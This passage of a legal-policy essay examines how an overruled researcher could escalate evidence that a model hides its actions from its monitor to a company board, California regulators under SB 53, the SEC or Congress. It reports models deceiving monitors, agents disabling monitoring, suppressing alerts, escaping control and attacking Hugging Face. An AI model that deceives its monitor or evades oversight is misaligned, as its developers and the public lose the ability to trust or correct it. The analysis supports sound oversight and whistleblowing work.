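Delaware's courts have recognised a duty of oversight since the *Caremark* decision of 1996. Directors breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system that brings the company's central risks to their attention, or if they have such a system and consciously ignore its warnings, which lawyers call red flags. In both cases the person suing must show not just carelessness but bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty.

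*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned the first kind of failure. Three people died after Blue Bell Creameries sold ice cream contaminated with listeria. Managers had received reports of contamination for years. According to the complaint, the board had no committee on food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to tell directors about it. Blue Bell answered that it followed food regulations and that managers discussed operations with the board. Delaware's Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed. It held that this did not amount to board oversight, because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

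In the Boeing case (2021), shareholders sued after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. They alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no way for employees' safety complaints to reach it. They also alleged that the directors treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem and left the aircraft flying. Delaware's Court of Chancery accepted that the first crash was a red flag and let the claims against the directors go forward. The parties settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid, and Boeing agreed to appoint an ombudsman for certain employees and a director with safety expertise.

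A frontier developer's lawyer would take both decisions seriously, because it would be hard for an AI company to argue that its models' behaviour is a side issue. Anthropic has made that even harder by warning investors, in the risk factors of its IPO filing, that its models may behave in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways", as IBTimes Australia reports in *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. A board that never discussed misalignment after such a warning would resemble Blue Bell's.

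Directors' duty of oversight gives boards a reason to have a reporting system, but OpenAI and Anthropic both already have one. The researcher would have to rely on the directors' duty not to ignore red flags, and a disputed finding is a weak red flag. Delaware's judges look for signs that the company is breaking the law or endangering people, and they have been reluctant to hold directors liable for misjudging business risk. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed oversight claims against Citigroup's directors over losses on subprime mortgages, despite plenty of public warnings about that market. If a letter reported that a model may be concealing its actions but named no law or likely victim, a court could easily treat it as a similar warning about business risk. The letter would be stronger if it explained how the same facts might breach California's SB 53, which also requires large developers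 to update their directors quarterly on reports from staff.

Even an excellent letter obliges the directors to do little. Suppose they put it on the agenda, ask the executives for a response, hear that the feature tracks task difficulty, and record their reasons for accepting that explanation. They have almost certainly met their duty, even if the explanation is wrong and nobody has tested it. Directors breach this duty when they ignore a warning in bad faith, and a reasonable-looking discussion is usually enough to rebut that charge.

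Executives may feel more pressure than directors. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight, which includes reporting red flags upward. An executive who received the researcher's evidence and deliberately kept it from the board would risk personal liability.

### Who can sue, and why they usually lose

Only shareholders can enforce this duty, so the researcher cannot do so as an employee, and neither can a member of the public whom the model harms. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company. Many employees own shares, but they would face the same obstacles as other shareholders.

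Shareholders must first persuade the court that asking the board to bring the case would be futile, usually because at least half the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability or lack independence from someone who does. They need specific facts to show this before they can use the ordinary powers of a lawsuit to demand documents and question witnesses. They must then prove bad faith. The company must also have suffered a loss, so shareholders normally have to wait until something has gone badly wrong. The judge in *Caremark* called this possibly the hardest theory in corporate law to win on. *Marchand* and Boeing are famous partly because they survived a motion to dismiss, and neither led to a finding at trial that the directors were liable.

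A researcher who writes to the board should address the letter to all the members of the relevant committee, send it through the corporate secretary, and ask for it to be included in the papers for their next meeting. A warning in the board papers is much easier for shareholders to find later than one in a director's private inbox. Shareholders can ask to inspect a company's records before suing, but since Delaware amended its law in 2025, this right has mostly covered formal documents such as minutes and the papers directors receive for meetings.

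Public benefit status adds less than its name suggests. Directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public purpose. This protects a board that wants to delay a profitable model, but it does not let the affected people sue a board that refuses to delay it. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that the form does not make directors directly accountable to stakeholders other than shareholders. Shareholders can sue over how directors strike this balance, but the statute gives directors wide latitude as long as their decision is informed, disinterested and not one that every sensible person would reject.

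A stock market listing makes it easier to bring that claim. In a privately held public benefit corporation, shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed one, they need 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported, while OpenAI was still privately held. At the offering price, Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Two per cent of that is $22 billion, about 11,000 times the $2 million now required. A few long-serving employees could probably reach $2 million together.

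Listing also gives Anthropic an audit committee with a complaints line, and many shareholders who might sue after an accident but have little say beforehand. The Trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from some requirements on independent directors. KSL reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominations and governance committee.

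### OpenAI's board in November 2023

The best-known case of insiders taking a complaint to an AI company's board led OpenAI's directors to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, on 17 November 2023. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and also a director, testified in a later lawsuit that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct at the independent directors' request. He said he had sent it in a form that would disappear because he feared a leak. Much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and he admitted he had not checked some of her second-hand claims with the people they concerned.

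The board believed the complaint and used its greatest power by removing Altman as CEO. He was back within days, after almost all the staff threatened to leave and investors pressed for his return. Stokel-Walker notes that most of the directors who had removed him then left.

The case is weak evidence about how a board would treat a misalignment finding. The memo concerned a person's honesty and management, and the directors did not have to judge a model's behavior. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal and concluded that it came from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety. But Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the directors had reason to doubt what they were told about safety but no good way to check it.

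The researcher in the invented case also reached the board differently from Sutskever, who had a seat on OpenAI's board and was invited by its independent members to provide evidence. But the researcher would be asking for much less. Staff and investors rebelled against the sudden removal of a popular chief executive, and they might well have tolerated a three-week release delay for another experiment. The events of 2023 suggest that directors who overrule management need reasons they can explain to the staff, not that a board can never win an argument with management. OpenAI's directors never gave a detailed public account of their reasons at the time.

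### Whether directors should judge the finding

A researcher has good reason to take the dispute to the board. The board has authority over everything the company does, including its own staff's use of a model, which a power limited to releases might not cover. Directors are entitled to see confidential material, so the researcher can show them the logs and identify the feature without sending trade secrets outside the company. They also have a legal duty to the company as a whole, whereas the executive who approved the release has a decision to defend. Directors are arguably the right people inside the company to decide how much risk to accept, and at OpenAI they must do so without regard to profit.

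Directors meet only occasionally and learn most of what they know from management. Financial pressure also limits their independence. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due within a year, according to The Tech Portal. Even a director who owns no shares can see that a long delay could harm a company with those bills. Dario Amodei promised on the day of the listing that Anthropic would take as long as necessary over safety and "not bend to either business or political pressure", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports. He may well mean it, but the same executives would still decide when they have taken long enough.

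These objections count most against asking directors to rule on the science, but directors can help without doing that. In the invented case, the researcher could ask the board only to have someone who took no part in approving the release run the comparison between tasks of equal difficulty. A director with no background in machine learning can understand why that comparison matters and see that nobody has made it. The request would take little work to carry out and accuses no one of bad faith, and a refusal recorded in the minutes would reflect badly on the board.

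The usefulness of the answer would then depend on who provides it. If the directors pass the request to the chief executive, who gives it to the team that first proposed the explanation about difficulty, the researcher will probably get the same explanation again. If they hire an outsider with access to the model, that person can test the finding.

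## Whether California's SB 53 covers a disputed finding

If the directors won't order an independent test either, the researcher can take the finding to California. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires AI developers to report certain incidents and forbids them from misleading anyone about catastrophic risk. It also added a chapter to the state's Labor Code that protects employees who report dangers or breaches of the Act.

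The Act applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The heavier duties, including the duty to publish and follow a safety framework, apply only to large developers, meaning those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. According to LawAI, OpenAI was the only publicly known large developer as of January 2026. Anthropic has a framework for complying with the Act, so it evidently expects the heavier duties to apply to it too.

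### Who may report, and to whom

The new chapter protects a "covered employee", which the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". One of the four kinds of critical safety incident is a model deceiving its developer. The researcher's job in the invented case is to look for such deception, so the company would struggle to argue that the chapter doesn't apply.

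An engineer who noticed the same misreports while repairing the monitor's software would be less clearly covered. LawAI thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but a court could read the definition as covering only safety staff who deal with catastrophic risks.

That engineer could still rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe that they are reporting a violation of the law. Before SB 53, breaking a voluntary safety framework usually broke no law. Now a large developer that breaks its framework also violates state law, and any employee can report it. But if nobody has broken the law, only covered employees are protected when they report a danger.

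Contractors have neither protection. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the nearly final bill, lists the removal of contractors among the changes lawmakers made to satisfy opponents. LawAI notes that AI companies often use contractors for safety testing, and thinks some who work full-time for one company might persuade a court that they are really employees. The Labor Code does not cover staff whose contracts fall under another state's or country's law.

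A covered employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) criticizes the Act for not specifying which attorney general it means. This probably matters little, since the United States attorney general is a federal authority. It is less clear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. The list omits journalists, the public and outside evaluators.

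The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows a danger or a violation. LawAI considers this standard friendly to whistleblowers, and leadership's disagreement doesn't by itself make a belief unreasonable. But the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that every element of the legal test is met. A researcher could have excellent reasons to think that the model conceals its actions but no good reason to think that the concealment could kill more than 50 people.

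### The internal channel the law requires

SB 53 also requires a large developer to provide a "reasonable internal process" for covered employees to report a danger or a violation anonymously. Employees need only believe in good faith that their information indicates one. The company must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing.

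SB 53 requires more than some companies offer voluntarily. OpenAI's Compliance team can keep a safety concern from the board's committee, but if the concern qualifies under SB 53, the company must tell its directors about it within about three months. A researcher should therefore state in the report that it is a disclosure under section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, and name the danger or violation. However, the directors would not have to act on the report, and three months may be too long if the release is next week.

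LawAI points out that employees can use the channel if they act in good faith, but the ban on retaliation protects them only if they have reasonable cause for their belief. Someone who reports a sincere hunch and is then identified may therefore have no claim under the chapter. The Act also doesn't explicitly forbid a company to look for the author of a report. In the invented case, the company would hardly need to look, because everyone who attended the argument about the feature would recognise the table.

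### Danger from a catastrophic risk

A covered employee can report that a catastrophic risk from the developer's work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. A risk is catastrophic if it is foreseeable and material, and if the developer's work with a model could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in share prices doesn't count. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

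- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Parts of the definition fit the invented case. It includes risks from a developer's own use of a model, so it can apply even though the model is unreleased. A model that hides its actions from its monitor is arguably evading its developer's control. But the table doesn't show how 40 inaccurate reports could lead to a disaster on the required scale.

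Whether SB 53 covers the finding depends partly on what the model hid. Falsely claiming to have run software tests would not obviously lead to 50 deaths, but copying passwords for a customer's power network and concealing it could do so fairly directly. The company's own documents could also help the researcher's case. If the company judged catastrophic sabotage unlikely in its risk assessment because the monitor would catch it, evidence that the model misleads the monitor undermines that judgment.

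LawAI objects that a risk of 49 deaths, or of hundreds of deaths in separate incidents, would not meet the law's threshold. It worries that employees will keep quiet because they can't calculate whether a new kind of risk is big enough. The reasonable-cause standard reduces this problem because employees don't have to prove a number, but it doesn't remove the problem, because a general fear of deceptive models is not a "specific" danger.

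### An unreported safety incident

Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. An employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company failed to make either report as required can report a violation.

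Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm. The fourth occurs when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". The model must do this outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". This fourth kind comes closest to a misalignment finding. Luskin's list of critical safety incidents omits it, so her complaint that they are all dramatic events is too broad.

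The hypothetical finding easily meets two of the requirements, because the model gave false accounts to its own developer's monitor and did so during ordinary work. The same numbers would not count if the researcher had obtained them by tempting the model to lie in a test of deception. If a model deceived its monitor during a test of its biological knowledge, that probably would count, because the test was not designed to elicit deception.

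The next requirement raises the same question that leadership decided against the researcher. The words "to subvert" suggest purpose, and a model that garbles its reports on hard tasks has none. The Act doesn't define "deceptive techniques", so it is unclear whether the term covers a trained reflex, like the one that may have led the loan model to write harshly about certain applicants. A state lawyer would probably want the missing comparison between tasks of equal difficulty before alleging that the company had hidden an incident.

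The deception must also demonstrate a material increase in catastrophic risk, so proof of concealment alone would not be enough. The threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage applies here too, which makes this ground harder to establish than the previous one unless the researcher can show that the model hid something dangerous.

The company could also argue that it never "discovered" an incident, since its leadership concluded that the misreports were mistakes. The Act doesn't specify whose knowledge counts or whether a suspicion starts the 15-day reporting period. It has no good-faith exception for failing to report, so if a court decided that a researcher's discovery is the company's discovery, leadership's sincere disagreement might be no defence.

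Any member of the public can also report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. The report must give the incident's date, a short description, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. The Labor Code's new chapter doesn't list the office as a recipient of protected disclosures, though LawAI points out that section 1102.5 protects employees who report a violation of law to any government agency.

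### A broken promise or a misleading statement

A large developer must follow its published framework, and the framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects. One is the catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". The hypothetical finding falls within that subject. But the company chooses what to promise. If its framework says only that the company takes oversight seriously, leadership can dismiss the finding without violating the framework.

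The researcher has a much better case if the company promised in its framework that, before a release, it would investigate any sign that a model is circumventing oversight. Nobody measured the difficulty of the tasks, so the company arguably did not investigate. The researcher could make that complaint without proving that the model concealed anything.

The complaint must concern the document the company uses to comply with the Act, which at Anthropic is the *Frontier Compliance Framework* rather than the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. A company can change its promises if it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days, but that shouldn't excuse an earlier breach.

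The Act also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers may not mislead anyone about their compliance with their frameworks either. When they release a new model, they must publish a transparency report summarising their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The ban on misleading statements is not limited to public ones, so it should cover these confidential summaries too.

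Suppose the invented developer says in its transparency report that the monitor protects against sabotage because it receives an accurate account of everything the model does. The company knows of 40 inaccurate accounts in 1,000 tasks, so the statement is false whether the model lied or made mistakes, and the researcher doesn't have to win the argument about the feature.

Suppose instead that the report says the company found no evidence that the model deceives its monitor. Leadership would rely on an exception for statements that were both "made in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances". The executives may well be sincere, but they had seen the researcher's table and rejected it because of an explanation nobody had tested, though testing it would have taken fairly little effort. A written objection from before the release would be the best evidence that their statement was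 unreasonable.

If leadership had ordered the comparison and the feature had stopped predicting misreports, the exception would probably protect the company even if later research proved the researcher right. The Act requires reasonable honesty, and a company can meet that standard and still be wrong about a model. A transparency report that never mentions the monitor would also be hard to challenge, because the researcher would have to find another statement that the omission made misleading.

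| Ground | Employees protected | Main weakness in the invented case | Fact that would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger from a catastrophic risk | Covered employees only | No path from the misreports to 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | The model hid an action that could cause harm on that scale |
| Unreported safety incident | All employees | Concealment is in dispute, and so is the increase in catastrophic risk | The model hid dangerous conduct, and further tests rule out mistakes |
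| Breach of the framework | All employees | The framework may promise very little | A specific promise that the company did not keep |
| False or misleading statement | All employees | There may be no suitable statement, or leadership's belief may have been reasonable | A published claim that the 40 logs contradict |

The researcher has the strongest case if the company made a false or misleading statement about the monitor as a safeguard against catastrophic risk. The next strongest case is that the company broke a specific promise. Either would let the researcher begin with facts that leadership accepts. The researcher should therefore reread everything the company has published about the model, as well as the logs, before writing to the state.

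### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. OpenAI had treated its new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that this level required safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its overseers, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards weren't necessary. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and experts' judgment indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law.

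Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little of companies, which can choose and change their own safety plans but must not violate them or lie about them. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state". There is no public sign that it ruled on the complaint or sought a penalty.

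OpenAI argued in its defence that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the model wasn't capable of long-range autonomy. Anyone can judge the wording by reading the framework, but only OpenAI had the evidence on the model's autonomy, and the Midas Project had no way to examine it. An employee who had run the autonomy tests could have given the state that evidence.

The Act's good-faith exception covers statements but not breaches of a framework. A court that read the framework as the Midas Project did could find a violation even if OpenAI honestly read it differently. But a vague promise makes the company's reading easier to accept. A misalignment researcher can expect the same reply from their own company, especially where the framework leaves the decision to a "holistic judgment".

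### What the state can do with a report

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, of up to $1 million per violation. The attorney general can also pass an employee's report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency, after considering risks to trade secrets and security. The report is exempt from public records requests. From 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymised annual summary of such reports.

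SB 53 does not require the Attorney General to investigate a report, answer the researcher or reach a conclusion about the model. If the report reveals a danger but no violation, the Attorney General has nothing to enforce under the Act.

Covered employees can use the whistleblower hotline that the attorney general's office already runs. The office must keep the caller's identity and employer confidential during its initial review, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, so LawAI goes too far in saying that the outside channels have no confidentiality requirements. The office then refers the call to whichever authority seems appropriate. The researcher should ask which authority that will be and whether anyone there can interpret an internal feature of a model.

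The Office of Emergency Services has weaker powers. It collects incident reports and summaries of internal risk, and can forward the incident reports, but LawAI finds no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, hope that the office will tell developers in detail what their risk assessments must contain. That would help an overruled researcher greatly, because the state could require a company to test competing explanations. But the Act tells the office only to set up a way to submit the summaries, and lets developers propose their own schedule. The office would need a broad reading of its powers to do more.

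California has begun recruiting people who could understand a technical report. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the attorney general planned to recruit an AI expert and "investigative technologists". Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*, drawing on a Reuters interview, reports that his office has also announced a programme on AI oversight, accountability and regulation to build its expertise. Neither account mentions interpretability, and one expert may not know how to check whether a model's internal feature tracks difficulty or deceit.

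AI company staff had little confidence in the government before these plans took effect. Ganz and Koch cite a survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded. Every respondent was "not very confident" or "not confident at all" that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Ganz and Koch don't give the number of respondents, and people who distrust the government may have been more likely to answer.

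### California's case against OpenAI

The state's most important enforcement action so far relies on older laws. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance statute, but not SB 53.

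Under these laws, the attorney general is asking a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. SB 53's own enforcement clause provides only for civil penalties.

Some of the allegations resemble the invented finding. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes Bonta's claim that OpenAI developed models that "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". He also cited OpenAI's own report that agents it used internally could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. He presents this conduct as evidence that OpenAI's safety assurances were deceptive. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has published technical and independent reports on the incident.

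A researcher may also be able to report a disputed finding as a suspected violation of the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices whether or not they involve a catastrophic risk. If the invented developer told customers that its monitoring was reliable while it knew of the 40 misreports, an employee could probably report that under section 1102.5 without having to connect the misreports to 50 deaths.

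The case also shows why the state needs people with inside knowledge. The complaint says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta's office subpoenaed the company in late September, but it says OpenAI refused to give details of the full set of incidents and sent mostly public material, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. No court has tested either account yet.

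The L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Attorney General Bonta's office is asking anyone with relevant information to come forward. In an earlier notice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), the California Department of Justice also asked for information about "any similar cybersecurity incidents or risks". A disputed finding about concealment might not fit that description, but an official already investigating how monitors were deceived would see its relevance more readily than a hotline operator.

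The state sued about four months after the attack, even though that case had a victim and a public confession. A researcher with a disputed finding and a release date next week can't expect a court order in time. It is more sensible to ask the office to find out whether anyone has compared tasks of equal difficulty. The report could quote the company's statement about the monitor, summarise the 40 logs and explain both interpretations. Under SB 53, a company can't use a confidentiality agreement to stop a covered employee from making a protected report, but that rule doesn't settle how much of the company's data the employee may copy.

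Private groups can't sue for SB 53's penalties, but some are suing under the Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks court orders against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over incidents in which AI agents escaped control. Public Citizen and two other organisations joined the suit. The plaintiffs' lawyers might value the researcher's evidence, but SB 53 doesn't protect an employee who gives it to them.

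### What critics and defenders expect of the law

Luskin thinks the Act's qualifications make it "all but unusable for whistleblowers", because companies will contest each one in court. Her criticism is persuasive where an employee reports only a danger, but much less so where a company has broken its framework or misled the public, because the Act then requires no death toll and protects every employee. LawAI regards those reports as the Act's main success, noting that employees can for the first time correct their company's claims about frontier safety, though only to the authorities.

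Ganz and Koch object that the Act shifts the burden to individuals. A company that learns of a new danger after its assessment generally has no duty to tell the state until harm occurs, whereas an employee who reports it may lose their career. There is a partial exception when a model deceives its developer. The company must report the deception even if no one has been hurt, provided it materially increases catastrophic risk. But the company is the first to judge whether this has happened, and in a disputed case it has already decided that there was no deception.

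In 2024, current and former employees of AI companies asked the companies not to punish people who disclosed risks publicly after other processes had failed. An overruled researcher is the sort of person they had in mind, but SB 53 does not explicitly protect that person for speaking to the public. A reasonable argument for the omission is that a detailed account of how a model evades its monitor could help others misuse it.

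The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of an early version of the bill, argues that most government bodies lack the expertise to evaluate these models without help from insiders, whom it calls "the last line of defense" when commercial incentives prevail. The bill's sponsors added that researchers and engineers would probably be the first to notice a serious risk, but that their contracts might forbid them to report it. The Act addresses that contractual barrier, at least for reports to the authorities, but its defenders never claimed that it would settle scientific disputes.

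OpenAI now says it supports SB 53 and wants a stronger version. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. This requirement would cover another attack like the one on Hugging Face, but it would not help a researcher whose model misled only its own developer.

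An earlier version of the bill required independent audits of developers from 2030, which would have helped a researcher more. The Assembly committee lists the audit requirement among those legislators dropped to answer opponents. Auditors would have come to the company whether or not an employee complained, and a researcher could have shown them the table. According to Ganz and Koch, lawmakers also removed protection for outside evaluators at the last minute, so a company can use a confidentiality agreement to stop an evaluator from taking the same concern to the state.

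## Reporting to federal, other state and European authorities

California's attorney general can sue over a false statement or a broken promise, but no American agency is responsible for deciding whether a model is misaligned. SB 53 protects reports to federal authorities, although LawAI notes that none of them has established jurisdiction over catastrophic risks from AI. The European Commission, however, can now examine a company's model directly.

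*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that the United States has no single whistleblower law. The general federal statute covers only government employees. Private-sector workers depend on laws about particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most warnings about AI safety fall outside them. To get federal protection today, a researcher has to present the finding as evidence of wrongdoing that one of these laws covers, most plausibly that the company misled its investors.

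### The Securities and Exchange Commission

The SEC can act if the company made a materially misleading statement to investors about the model, but not on a complaint that only says the model hides its actions. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Unlike SB 53, securities law doesn't require a risk of 50 deaths.

If the invented developer's prospectus describes the monitor as a reliable check on the model, the 40 misreports in 1,000 tasks contradict that description, whatever caused them. Since California sued OpenAI over its runaway agents, an investor could reasonably care whether a developer's monitoring works. The company would answer that investors don't care about a 4% error rate in an internal tool, and that argument might have succeeded a few years ago.

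The company might say in its prospectus only that it *believes* its monitoring is effective. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't misleading just because it turns out to be wrong, but it can be if the company leaves out facts about how it formed the opinion. One of the court's examples was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. A developer that dismissed the researcher's table without measuring task difficulty is in a similar position, and the SEC wouldn't need to decide what the feature means to establish that the developer skipped that measurement.

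Companies can also mislead investors by describing a problem as a possibility when it has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet for saying that its risks had not materially changed when executives knew of a security flaw in its social network, Google+. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models may behave in misaligned ways, and other developers will probably use similar language. But the researcher's claim would be harder to make than the shareholders' was, because leadership in the invented case denies that the model is misaligned, whereas nobody disputed that the Google+ flaw existed. If the company says nothing about misalignment, the claim is harder still, because the Supreme Court held in 2024 that pure silence does not violate the SEC's main antifraud rule.

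The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of companies with publicly registered securities from retaliation when they report suspected shareholder fraud or breaches of the SEC's rules to a federal agency, a member of Congress or their own supervisor. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also covers private companies, but in 2018 the Supreme Court limited its protection against retaliation to people who have reported to the SEC.

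Now that Anthropic is publicly listed, federal law protects a researcher there who tells a manager that the company's filings overstate what the monitor can do. A researcher at OpenAI, which was still private when Anthropic listed, would have to write to the SEC first to be protected.

Under Dodd-Frank, the SEC also pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects because of their reports, if those penalties exceed $1 million. People can report anonymously through a lawyer. If someone reports inside the company first and goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC uses the date of the internal report, which matters because awards depend on bringing new information. The SEC forbids companies to use confidentiality agreements to block such reports, and insiders relied on that rule in a 2024 complaint about OpenAI's agreements.

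The SEC can subpoena documents, question executives and seek penalties or a court order against further misleading statements, but it cannot keep a model off the market. In 2025 it set up a unit of about 30 lawyers and fraud specialists for cyber and emerging technologies, though its AI cases have been much simpler than one about a misalignment finding would be. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) cites two investment advisers that settled charges of exaggerating their use of AI. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year. A report that compares the prospectus's claims with the logs is much more likely to get its attention than one about interpretability.

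### The federal testing centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests advanced models and would understand the researcher's table better than the SEC. CAISI works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a voluntary basis, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). It cannot order a company to hand over a model or change one, and it has not published a reporting channel for company employees. A covered employee in California could argue that CAISI is a "federal authority" under SB 53, though no court has decided whether a testing office without regulatory powers counts.

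A June 2026 executive order invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before wider release. Mondaq's *AI* (2026) explains that classified benchmarks of cyber capability determine which models qualify, and that the order creates no licensing requirement. The hypothetical model wouldn't qualify merely because it misreports its actions.

In June 2026, the federal government nevertheless imposed export controls on models it considered dangerous, forcing Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from the public. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that members of both parties demanded to know the legal basis, and that the Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month while reserving the right to reconsider. The episode shows that the federal government can act within days when it wants to, but it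 left no procedure for researchers to submit evidence and no standard for judging that evidence.

Two bills would create federal channels for reporting a finding. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, run a voluntary programme for collecting AI failures and flaws. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would add a voluntary incident-reporting system and a framework for testing models before release, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A national database could help a researcher show that other developers had seen the same pattern, but neither bill's description mentions a power to settle disputed reports.

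### Members of Congress

Anyone can write to a member of Congress. A member cannot delay a release, but a congressional committee can subpoena the logs, question executives under oath and publish what it learns. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses in November and plan to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents. A researcher who writes in early 2027 may find a committee already looking for such evidence.

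Few people in Congress could evaluate a misalignment finding. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Jay Obernolte, a Republican who leads on AI legislation in the House, is an exception. He is a computer engineer with a graduate degree in artificial intelligence. More than two dozen House members recently formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of AI incidents with help from members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community. That could be useful after an attack, but a caucus has no subpoena power, and the industry contacts may include the executives who overruled the finding.

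A researcher who reports to a member of Congress may not be legally protected. Sarbanes-Oxley covers such reports only if they concern fraud or securities violations, and it is unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority under SB 53.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

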